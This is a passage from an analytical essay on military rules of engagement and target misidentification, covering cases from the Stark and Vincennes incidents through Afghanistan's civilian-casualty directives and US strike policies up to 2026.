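The third change came after American and Iranian forces fought a one-day battle in the southern Gulf on 18 April 1988. Before this change, American ships could manoeuvre to deter Iranian attacks on neutral merchant vessels but could fire only in self-defence. President Ronald Reagan then allowed them to engage Iranian warships in the act of attacking neutral merchant vessels. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, calls this an even more aggressive expansion of the earlier rules.

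Captains also knew what had happened to Stark's officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and that both left the service. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, listed the Stark incident among the reasons the Vincennes fired.

### USS Vincennes fired

On the morning of 3 July, an Iranian gunboat fired at a Vincennes helicopter. The ship approached a group of gunboats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule, from Bandar Abbas airport, which the Iranian air force also used. Its route passed almost over the ship.

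The United States had not declared Iran's forces hostile, and the ship was operating under peacetime rules. The captain, Will Rogers, therefore had to decide whether the aircraft showed hostile intent, but the crew spent most of its effort trying to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a radio query with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout, but the sailor responsible for identification saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team concluded that this code probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. In the team's account, the sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around the airport for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much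 further than normal, so the parked aircraft's reply could reach the ship. The sailor attached its code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. Another sailor labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of Rogers.

Vincennes then sent warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The airliner's pilot probably heard none of them, because he was busy climbing and talking to two control centres, and Fogarty thought that he was not monitoring the civilian distress channel. Even if he had heard them, he might not have known they were meant for him, since they did not clearly identify the aircraft and some addressed an "Iranian F-14". Rogers also allowed his crew to point a weapons radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot has equipment that detects this and might turn away, but airliners do not normally carry such equipment. These tests could show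 that an aircraft was harmless only if it responded, and this airliner was very unlikely to respond.

Rogers first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. His superior, who had no data link to check the identification, agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers waited at 20 miles because the aircraft was not sending the radar signals he would expect from an attacker. He fired when it was about 10 miles away. According to Fogarty, he had known of the possible threat for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. He spent most of that time fighting the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the room.

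### What the tapes recorded

Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that recorded what its sensors detected and what appeared on many of the operators' consoles. Specialists found the recordings excellent, and testimony from people aboard a nearby frigate, USS Sides, supported them. The recordings contradicted the Vincennes crew's accounts on several points.

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported or later recalled |
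|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civilian code only | Civilian code and a military code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude when the missiles left | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Steady, inside the civilian air corridor | Leaving the corridor for an attack |

Some of this was faulty memory. One supervisor insisted that he couldn't get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind, and Fogarty traced it to the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

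But reports that the aircraft was descending reached Rogers before he fired. They came mainly from a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator, who repeated them whenever there was a gap on the crowded internal circuit and was yelling by the end. His own console must have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer was reading out the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship and he or his listeners mistook it for altitude.

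Whichever it was, a glance at another console would have exposed the mistake. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had one in front of him but did not look at it. The adviser told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" people he knew to be reliable. Rogers could not easily check for himself, because the large screens showed an aircraft's course and speed but not its altitude. He relied on better-trained operators to read the smaller displays.

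The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether these errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have been decisive. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

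If Crowe was right, any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during a battle, flew towards the ship and failed to answer would have been in nearly the same danger, even if the crew had read every instrument correctly. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was linked to the gunboats "until proved otherwise". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the aircraft, which is the reverse of the treaty rule on doubt.

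Crist's view fits the evidence better. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had already held his fire once because he lacked one piece of evidence, radar signals, so he might also have waited if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing steadily. But he could have waited only seconds longer, because the ship's missiles could not hit a target that was too close.

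Identifying the aircraft as an F-14 was also weaker evidence of an attack than the crew assumed. In the month to 2 July, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft, including seven to F-14s, and only two were to airliners. These figures made it reasonable to expect a challenged aircraft to be military, but gave little reason to expect it to attack, since the inquiry mentions no attack by any of these military aircraft. On 2 July, USS Halsey had warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing. Iran had also rarely used fighters against ships since August 1986. The danger on 3 July was higher than the figures suggest because a battle was under way, and Iranian fighters had taken off during the battle in April.

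Eighteen miles away, the captain of USS Sides watched the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat. He considered its path, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was a scheduled airliner, and an observer recalled growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft. The captain had an easier decision because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading for it. The released timeline does not show anyone telling Vincennes about these doubts.

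The Navy disciplined nobody for the shootdown. Crist sent Rogers's air-defence adviser a private letter of censure for passing on unchecked information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. A captain comparing the two cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier for his career than shooting. The comparison is imperfect, because Brindel and his officers had also failed to keep their ship ready.

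### Later wrong strikes

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which enforced a no-fly zone. The helicopters' transponders were using the wrong code for that area, and the fighters' other electronic query got no reliable friendly reply. The rules required identification, so the pilots flew past for a look and mistook the helicopters for Soviet-built Hinds of the Iraqi air force. When the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement about their type. The crew of an American radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighters. The encounter lasted about eight minutes, and the helicopters were no danger to the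 jets, so the pilots could have taken another look.

In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at radars. The crew had about one minute to respond. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the jet's transponder had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive the wider air picture. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

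Iran's forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had moved it and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching Tehran. The operator reported it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to hold fire unless he had approval, but he fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. This account comes from the state that fired the missiles, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised it for explaining too little about the decisions of more senior officials.

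Analysts watched the target of the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 for about eight hours, so speed cannot explain the mistake. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport. The analysts were following a white Toyota and had intelligence that the Islamic State would use such a car. As they watched, they interpreted more and more of the driver's ordinary errands, including his stops and the containers he loaded, as preparations for another bombing. The driver worked for an aid charity, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law and blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike.

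In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, after an evening of attacks by Houthi forces from Yemen. The crew mistook the jet for an incoming anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second American jet but missed. Navy investigators blamed too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake.

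### The sentries at Beirut

On 23 October 1983 a truck carrying explosives drove into the US Marine headquarters at Beirut airport and killed 241 Americans. The Marines were in Lebanon to help its government restore authority, and were not supposed to fight.

In Martins's reconstruction, the truck circled a parking lot twice, gathered speed, broke through a wire barrier and headed for a little-used gate. One sentry watched from a post sandbagged against snipers. Another loaded his rifle but did not fire. Neither had a magazine in his weapon when the truck appeared, although the rules on their pocket cards required one. They had only seconds left once the truck's behaviour was unmistakable.

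A Department of Defense commission concluded that the rules had "contributed to a mind-set" that made the Marines less ready for a terrorist attack. It did not blame the rules alone, and Martins also stresses that there were several causes. The unloaded rifles are better evidence of that mind-set than of a fault in what the rules permitted, because the card required more readiness than the sentries practiced. But Martins says the Marines had received contradictory rules, and a sentry unsure which rule applies may well choose the one that seems safer on an ordinary day.

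Looser rules would have done little to help a sentry in Beirut who still had to load his weapon. As on the Stark, the crucial failure came before anyone had to identify the attacker. Martins compares Beirut with the opposite error in Somalia in 1993, when an American soldier, James Mowris, killed an unarmed man who was fleeing. Mowris said he had fired a warning shot into the dirt. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide, but a senior officer later set the conviction aside. The court-martial also found that commanders had not stated the rules clearly, and the trial record shows that his platoon had no training on the written rules.

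### Sorting the causes

The wrong strikes differ enormously in how much time the operators had, and in each case someone could have found evidence against the identification.

| Wrong strike | Time available | What the operators believed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | A missile or hostile aircraft was approaching Tehran | The aircraft's true direction of flight |
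| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A missile was attacking the battery | The wider air picture, which the battery could not receive |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | An F-14 was diving towards the ship | The rising altitude on the crew's own consoles |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | About 8 minutes | Iraqi helicopters had entered the no-fly zone | The radar aircraft's record of friendly helicopters |
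| Kabul, 2021 | About 8 hours | The driver was preparing a car bomb | His job at an aid charity |

Time pressure made checking harder, especially for the Patriot crew and the Iranian operator, but it is a poor explanation for the cases as a group. Reading an altitude takes a second or two, and Rogers's adviser had more than a minute to do it. More time reduces mistakes only if people use some of it to look for evidence that they are wrong. The analysts in Kabul had hours, but they mostly collected more evidence that fit what they expected.

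**Expectation** contributed to both kinds of error. Stark's crew expected a harmless flight and missed an attack. Vincennes' crew had been warned of an Iranian operation over the holiday weekend and knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and they mistook a routine flight for an attack. A later US Naval Institute article on rules of engagement compares this to a day in 1939 when British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes. False radar returns had made an expected 3 enemy aircraft look like 30, and the pilots mistook the Hurricanes for the German fighters they were looking for. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that a warning changes how people take in an image.

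Crews who ignored past encounters would usually have judged worse, because most Iraqi flights were harmless to American ships and most aircraft that ships challenged were Iranian military ones. A commander therefore can't simply ban expectations. Crews went wrong when they stopped letting new evidence overturn what they expected.

**Identification signals failed** in most of the wrong strikes, though not always because equipment broke. On the Vincennes, the equipment worked as designed, but the operator attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. The Black Hawks sent a code that the fighter pilots were not checking for. In these cases, people treated a missing friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly or civilian aircraft also fail to reply, which crews seldom knew. An attacker can also be clearly identified before it strikes. The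 Stark's crew knew that the jet was Iraqi and military, but misjudged what it would do.

**Shared false reports** made weak evidence look strong. On the Vincennes, the crew announced a single momentary reading, displayed it as a label on the main screen, and then used it as the basis for a report to the admiral. The admiral relied on that report when he gave his agreement. Three other sailors supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

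The list of reasons for firing has the same weakness. Fogarty gives sixteen, and hardly any of them could distinguish an F-14 from an airliner. Seven do not describe the aircraft's behaviour, including the holiday warning, the memory of Stark and the possibility of a suicide attack. Four depend at least partly on reports that the recordings contradict. The other five, including the take-off from Bandar Abbas, the course towards the ship and the silence on the radio, would also fit an airliner climbing towards Dubai. One of those five, the absence of radar signals, had made Rogers hesitate, but Fogarty lists it as consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off.

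**Nobody had the job of disproving the identification.** One officer on Vincennes told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, but nobody followed up. The ship's experienced air-defence officer had been moved to a new position beside the captain, where he also had to report to headquarters by radio, and an inexperienced officer had taken his old post. Crist thought this removed a double check. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended assigning a separate team to challenge the assumptions behind a strike.

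A designated doubter would have helped most on the Vincennes, where the contrary evidence was on a screen in the room. In the Patriot battery the evidence was elsewhere, and without communications a doubter would have had little to check. None of the inquiries tested this remedy, and crews may soon ignore a doubter who objects to everything.

Sometimes the target can supply the missing evidence. In January 1989 two American F-14s met two Libyan fighters over the Mediterranean. The Americans turned away five times, and each time the Libyans turned back towards them, before the lead pilot decided to fire. Each turn gave the Libyans a chance to show that they did not mean to attack, though turning back does not prove that they did. The US Naval Institute's article adds that the pilot had enough distance to be this careful. Rogers did not have that distance, and his ship could not outrun an aircraft.

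### Decisions that nobody investigated

Governments open inquiries when people die, so if a crew misidentifies an airliner that then turns away, there is probably no report. The shootdown led to a formal investigation with hearings and recovered tapes, while the 150 challenges in the month before it produced a few lines of statistics. Those statistics give the types of aircraft challenged, but not how sure the crews were or how many crews had mislabeled a track.

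Investigators can't tell from the accidents alone how dangerous each cause is. Tense crews who expect an attack and pass on one another's reports may make correct decisions hundreds of times. To know whether expecting an attack raises the risk of a wrong strike, investigators would need to know how often crews also expected one when they decided correctly.

The American exercise off Libya in August 1981 shows why uneventful cases matter when judging signs of hostile intent. On the first day, carrier aircraft made about 30 interceptions involving more than 100 Libyan fighters. According to the US Naval Institute's article, all of the Libyans gave clear indications of hostile intent. The Americans held their fire, and none of the Libyans attacked. The next morning, two Libyan jets fired, and the Americans shot them down. If the description is accurate, signs that could have justified firing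 preceded an attack only about 2% of the time. An inquiry into the second morning alone would have found those signs and might well have concluded that they were reliable.

The surviving evidence from the chosen cases is also biased. The Aegis system recorded its data, while the account of the Stark attack relies more heavily on witnesses and radio transcripts. Iran did not give Fogarty the airliner's flight recorder. The investigators usually belonged to the organisation whose members had made the decision. They also knew how it had ended, which can make a console reading look obviously necessary when it was one of dozens of things the crew might have checked.

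Navies could correct part of this by auditing a random sample of challenges in which nothing happened. The same kind of recordings that exposed the false report of a descent would show how often crews in these routine cases describe an aircraft differently from what their instruments show.

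## What happened when the rules were loosened or tightened

Casualty records from Iraq and Afghanistan cover many more engagements than accident inquiries, which cover those that went badly. Commanders in both countries changed their rules during the wars, so civilian deaths can be compared before and after the changes. The comparisons are rough because troop numbers, enemy tactics and counting methods often changed at the same time.

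### Checkpoints and convoys

During the insurgency in Iraq, US troops harmed civilians mainly in "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers take increasingly severe steps against a car or person approaching a checkpoint or convoy. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), a study Larry Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, reports more than 500 civilian casualties from these incidents in the first half of 2005.

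Several veterans quoted in *Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) said that most people who came too close were harmless. They described drivers who had failed brakes, loud radios or no glasses, and others who were drunk, on the phone or rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer said that nine times out of ten the person wasn't paying attention.

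Soldiers learned a series of warnings called the "five Ss". In an early version they shouted, showed a weapon, shoved the person, fired a warning shot and then shot to kill. Those steps limited the force a soldier used after deciding that someone was hostile. A later version helped soldiers decide whether someone was hostile. They shouted, shocked the driver with a laser or spotlight, showed a weapon, took a split second to look again, and only then shot.

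An Army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers can presume bad intentions if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot. That presumption is safer when fewer innocent drivers miss the warning. Suppose that 1 car in 1,000 carries a bomb, that bombers ignore every warning, and that 1 innocent driver in 20 misses the first one. Out of 1,000 cars, one bomber and about 50 innocent drivers keep coming, so the chance that any one of those cars has a bomb is about 2%. If a second, different kind of warning stops nine-tenths of those innocent drivers, the chance rises to about 17%, and a third equally good warning raises it to about 67%. But a driver whose brakes have failed can't stop for any of the three, so continuing past repeated warnings is weaker evidence of a bomb than these figures imply.

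Repeating a warning can save lives. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a paper from the research organisation CNA, describes a soldier who had fired a warning flare at an approaching car. He noticed the air was hazy and decided he had time for a second flare. The driver saw that one and stopped.

US forces in Iraq changed their checkpoint tactics in mid-2005, and CNA reports a significant drop in casualties afterwards but gives no figure. CNA also found that soldiers tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required, which means that many probably had time to give another warning.

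Those lessons did not reach Afghanistan, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic compiled United Nations figures on civilians killed there by international and Afghan government forces in three kinds of operation.

| Year | Air strikes | Checkpoints, convoys and other force protection | Searches and night raids |
|---|---|---|---|
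| 2008 | 552 | 41 | Not counted separately |
| 2009 | 359 | 36 | 98 |
| 2010 | 171 | 45 | 80 |
| 2011 | 187 | 38 | 63 |
| 2012 | 126 | 14 | 54 |
| 2013 | 118 | 31 | 37 |

Commanders revised the escalation procedures in 2009, but deaths at checkpoints and around convoys barely changed until 2012. The number of US troops roughly doubled between 2008 and 2010, so the risk in each encounter may still have fallen.

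### What troops treated as hostile intent

*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston 2017) uses more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers to compare how American, British, French and German forces in Afghanistan interpreted self-defence and hostile intent. Troops shot civilians who drove too close to a convoy, and farmers whose digging looked like planting a bomb. During night raids they shot people who ran from their homes, because they interpreted running as a tactical manoeuvre. In Helmand province, a British journalist saw US soldiers shoot a man who was carrying a yellow container across a river, because insurgents made bombs from such containers. He was unarmed and had no bomb-making materials. The soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

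None of these readings was baseless, since insurgents did bury bombs, use yellow containers and run from raids. But farmers dig every day too.

American troops took the broadest view of hostile intent among the four forces. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic blames this partly on the 2005 standing rules, whose definition of "imminent" is wider than that of earlier American rules or NATO's. Many European soldiers worked under narrower self-defence laws and feared prosecution at home. One British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules meant a much higher risk of men "going home in bodybags". A human rights investigator described armed gangs in the Central African Republic who taunted French troops because they knew the rules kept the soldiers from intervening.

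The interviews show that these interpretations existed, but not how common they were. The Harvard researchers interviewed about 50 people, including troops who had served between 2001 and 2011, journalists and other experts. They did not randomly sample soldiers or shootings, and they acknowledge that nobody has published how many civilians were killed because troops misjudged hostile intent. The two studies overlap, because Gaston's first round of interviews in 2012 was part of the Harvard project. Both quote an investigator, very likely the same person, who called hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties. Better support comes from the US Army's own lessons-learned centre, which concluded that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence engagements.

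### How often troops misidentified the target

In a 2018 report for CNA, Lewis estimated that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In most of the other cases, troops hit a real military target and harmed civilians nearby. A later CNA report, which draws on about 2,000 incidents in several wars, repeats the estimate. In his 2013 study, Lewis had called misidentification the primary cause, which is a slightly stronger claim. None of the three publications lists the incidents behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot check how Lewis classified the doubtful ones.

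If the estimate is even roughly right, it explains why commanders' efforts between 2006 and 2008 failed. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near enemy fighters. Accurate, low-damage bombs help in that case, but not when the crew has mistaken a farmer for a fighter.

CNA describes soldiers in Kunar province in May 2011 who saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, once from near that spot. The four wore no headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack that followed killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17.

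In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours after an intelligence warning of an attack on American troops. As in Kabul eleven years later, there were hours in which to check the target. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 km from the troops. Analysts watching the video told the drone crew they could see children, but the crew did not pass this on to the commander on the ground. Helicopters fired on the convoy and stopped only when the pilots noticed brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

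### The 2009 restrictions in Afghanistan

In early May 2009, American air strikes killed at least 26 civilians in the Bala Baluk district of western Afghanistan by the US military's estimate, and about 140 by the Afghan government's. General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in mid-June and issued a new tactical directive on 2 July. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) described it as much clearer than earlier orders about air support and searches of Afghan homes. McChrystal told leaders to limit air strikes on houses, and accepted that this would sometimes put their troops at greater risk. He believed that each civilian death turned Afghans against the coalition, so he gave more weight to the harm of a wrong strike when setting the threshold for action.

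The change is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare the results of a decision they did not control. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, found that ISAF killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the directive and 0.02 afterwards. Insurgents harmed about 0.15 civilians per incident over the same months, and their rate did not fall similarly. If the fighting had simply moved away from populated areas, both rates should have fallen, so that explanation is less likely.

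Estimates of the overall fall in casualties differ. Felter and Shapiro report 28% fewer casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces in the year after the directive, while CNA reports a 20% reduction in the first year. CNA also found less harm per operation where it could measure the rate. Both sources warrant some caution, because Felter had led the ISAF advisory team that helped explain the policy to troops, and CNA's analysis had shaped the directive.

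Felter and Shapiro's rate began to fall in late May, before McChrystal had taken command, which makes it harder to credit the directive with the decline. They attribute the fall to senior leaders' new emphasis on civilian casualties. Their use of a four-week moving average may be another reason, because such an average drops about four weeks after a very bad incident whatever the troops do next, and the Bala Baluk strikes took place in early May. The lower rate lasted for months, so the averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

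According to The Nation (2013), the US command issued its directives in response to three incidents that killed as many as 300 civilians. Casualties usually fall after an exceptionally bad period even if new rules do nothing, so a comparison that starts from such a period can overstate the rules' effect. ISAF also had no reliable count of civilian casualties until 2009. If later counts included deaths that earlier ones would have missed, the real improvement was larger than the recorded one.

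ISAF's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that aircraft had supported troops in 30% to 40% of major clashes before the directive but in only about 10% afterwards. The fighting grew as more troops arrived, however, and US Air Force statistics show that aircraft released roughly 5,000 weapons over Afghanistan in 2008 and a similar number in 2010. Between those years, UN figures for civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69%. Weapon totals do not show what the bombs hit, but the fall in deaths suggests that crews and commanders chose their targets more carefully, as well as declining some requests for strikes.

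In the terms of the shooting experiments, ISAF's forces probably became better at discrimination as well as less ready to fire. Several of ISAF's changes could have produced that improvement. Units studied a village's normal routines before an operation and placed snipers in advance so that they would need air strikes less. Analysts reviewed past incidents and found specific faults. For example, some air strikes had begun in self-defence but continued after the danger had passed, and crews had been less careful about groups in the open than about people in buildings. ISAF issued new guidance on both problems.

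After General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, he issued a directive that gave protecting soldiers the same weight as protecting civilians and forbade junior commanders to add their own restrictions. Civilian deaths from air strikes rose slightly in 2011, to 187, and then fell to 126. Training, planning and casualty tracking continued, and they may have mattered more than exactly how the directive balanced the safety of soldiers and civilians.

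### Whether restraint cost soldiers' lives

Many soldiers believed that the tighter rules led to more American deaths. The Washington Times' *Increase in battlefield deaths linked to new rules of engagement in Afghanistan* (2013) reported that 499 Americans died in 2010, about three times as many as in 2008, while troop numbers roughly doubled, from 40,000 to 85,000. The death rate therefore rose from about 4 per 1,000 troops to about 6. In 2011, 419 died out of 100,000, which brought the rate back to about 4. The rise fits the critics' case, but the fall is harder for them to explain unless Petraeus's fairly modest changes to the rules caused most of it.

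A simpler explanation for the bad year, which James Russell of the Naval Postgraduate School gave the newspaper, is that US troops met more violence because they had gone on the offensive in Taliban-controlled Helmand. Homemade bombs also killed more NATO troops than anything else, and looser rules on returning fire do not stop a buried bomb from exploding. Critics reply that fighters who escape can plant more bombs.

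In September 2009 more than 150 Taliban fighters surrounded an American and Afghan force near the village of Ganjgal. Captain William Swenson asked repeatedly for air strikes, and headquarters refused for hours. Five Americans and eight Afghan soldiers died. An Army investigation blamed negligent leadership at the battalion's command post. Critics of the directive often cite the battle, though the directive had not taken away the right of self-defence.

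A restriction can make people more cautious than its wording requires. Felter and Shapiro quote a US Army Ranger commander who said his men complied partly because they feared getting their unit shut down. In another Ranger company, a platoon under fire with a seriously wounded man asked for a missile strike on a building, and headquarters told it to withdraw instead. Officers deciding on such requests may well remember the last commander who got into trouble, as captains in the Gulf remembered the Stark.

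In contrast to these cases, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties and no apparent harm to the mission, but it does not publish the data behind that finding. Restraint may also have protected soldiers indirectly. An ISAF study found that attacks on coalition troops rose for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that civilian casualties increased later violence in Afghanistan but had no similar effect in Iraq. So the benefit may depend on the war, and it goes to soldiers in later months rather than to the platoon that has to withdraw.

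Missing a threat could also harm civilians. Insurgents caused more than 80% of the civilian casualties in the 15 months that Condra and colleagues studied, according to Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*. Felter and Shapiro accept that the limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well, and think this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths.

There is fairly good evidence that the restrictions reduced wrong strikes. The evidence on soldiers' deaths is too weak to support the critics' claim that the rules were to blame, but it does not rule out that the rules contributed to some deaths.

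### Looser rules for air strikes after 2017

In 2017 the Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. Civilian deaths from international air strikes there rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019, according to Brown University's Costs of War project, cited in *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (The Diplomat, 2020).

Much of that increase came from a larger bombing campaign. US Air Force statistics show 1,337 weapons released over Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, an increase of about 455%. Civilian deaths per weapon therefore fell by about a fifth. The new rules contributed to the deaths by allowing many of the additional strikes, but they do not seem to have made each strike more dangerous. A lower threshold for action can kill more innocent people by producing more attacks, even if crews identify targets as well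 as before.

Very strict rules can also delay action. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula recalls planners telling him in 2015 that it could take over 45 days to approve a target in Syria, because some strikes required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage. But a strict written standard does not guarantee that civilians will be protected. The US military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from its air campaign in Iraq and Syria, and The New York Times found hundreds of uncounted deaths when it visited a sample of strike sites in those two countries and Afghanistan. Reviewers had often dismissed allegations after barely investigating them.

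### Strikes outside war zones, 2013 to 2026

Successive presidents have also tightened and loosened the separate rules for counterterrorism strikes in places such as Somalia and Yemen.

| | Obama, May 2013 | Trump, October 2017 | Biden, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | People who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Members of targeted groups, without proof of an individual threat | Individuals whom the president had approved as targets |
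| Certainty about the target | Near certainty | Reasonable certainty | Near certainty |
| Certainty that no civilian would be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty, with exceptions | Near certainty |
| Approval | Senior officials reviewed individual targets | Commanders decided within a plan for each country | The president approved targets in advance |

President Biden suspended the 2017 rules when he took office in January 2021. His administration's review found that the plans for some countries had kept the requirement of near certainty that women and children would not be hurt, but required only reasonable certainty for adult men.

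Presidents and commanders could get around all three sets of rules. A president could declare part of a country an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied, and President Trump did this for parts of Yemen and Somalia in early 2017. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in Somalia that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Commanders could also call a strike self-defence. In March 2016 US aircraft killed about 150 people at a training camp in Somalia, on the grounds that fighters there were about to attack American and African Union troops. Gaston counts large strikes in Somalia and Syria among the clearest signs that the US military had extended self-defence beyond protecting soldiers under fire.

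After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave commanders more authority to approve air strikes and raids without asking the White House. US forces carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year, well above the number in 2019. The strike count doesn't measure how well they identified their targets.

On 2 September 2025 the United States began attacking boats it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. Many legal scholars reject this claim. If there was no armed conflict, the people killed were criminal suspects, and the law of war did not permit killing them.

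Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials did not think they had to positively identify the individuals on a boat before striking it. They needed instead to link the boat to a designated group. This is status-based targeting in which the status attaches mainly to the boat, so a passenger or hired deckhand would count as a member of an enemy force.

These strikes destroy most of the evidence that could show a mistake. In October 2025 two men survived an attack on a semi-submersible vessel, and the United States sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia instead of putting them on trial. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. His release does not show that he was innocent, but the American identification was left untested. The US Coast Guard stops and searches suspected boats, so it learns when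 it is wrong. Senator Rand Paul, citing its figures, said that between a fifth and a quarter of the boats it boarded had no drugs. The intelligence behind the strikes may be more accurate than that, but boarding is a form of containment, and a mistaken boarding delays the crew by a few hours.

Meanwhile, the offices that studied such mistakes lost much of their capacity. CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the offices to a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during the first Trump administration. A 2022 plan then set out 133 actions for reducing civilian harm by September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four.

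That month, senior officials proposed closing or shrinking the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but staff left and the steering committee stopped meeting. The Army also ended funding for a shared database of incidents and for instructors who taught "red teams" to challenge a proposed target. The Air Force's inspector general had recommended that kind of challenge after the Kabul strike.

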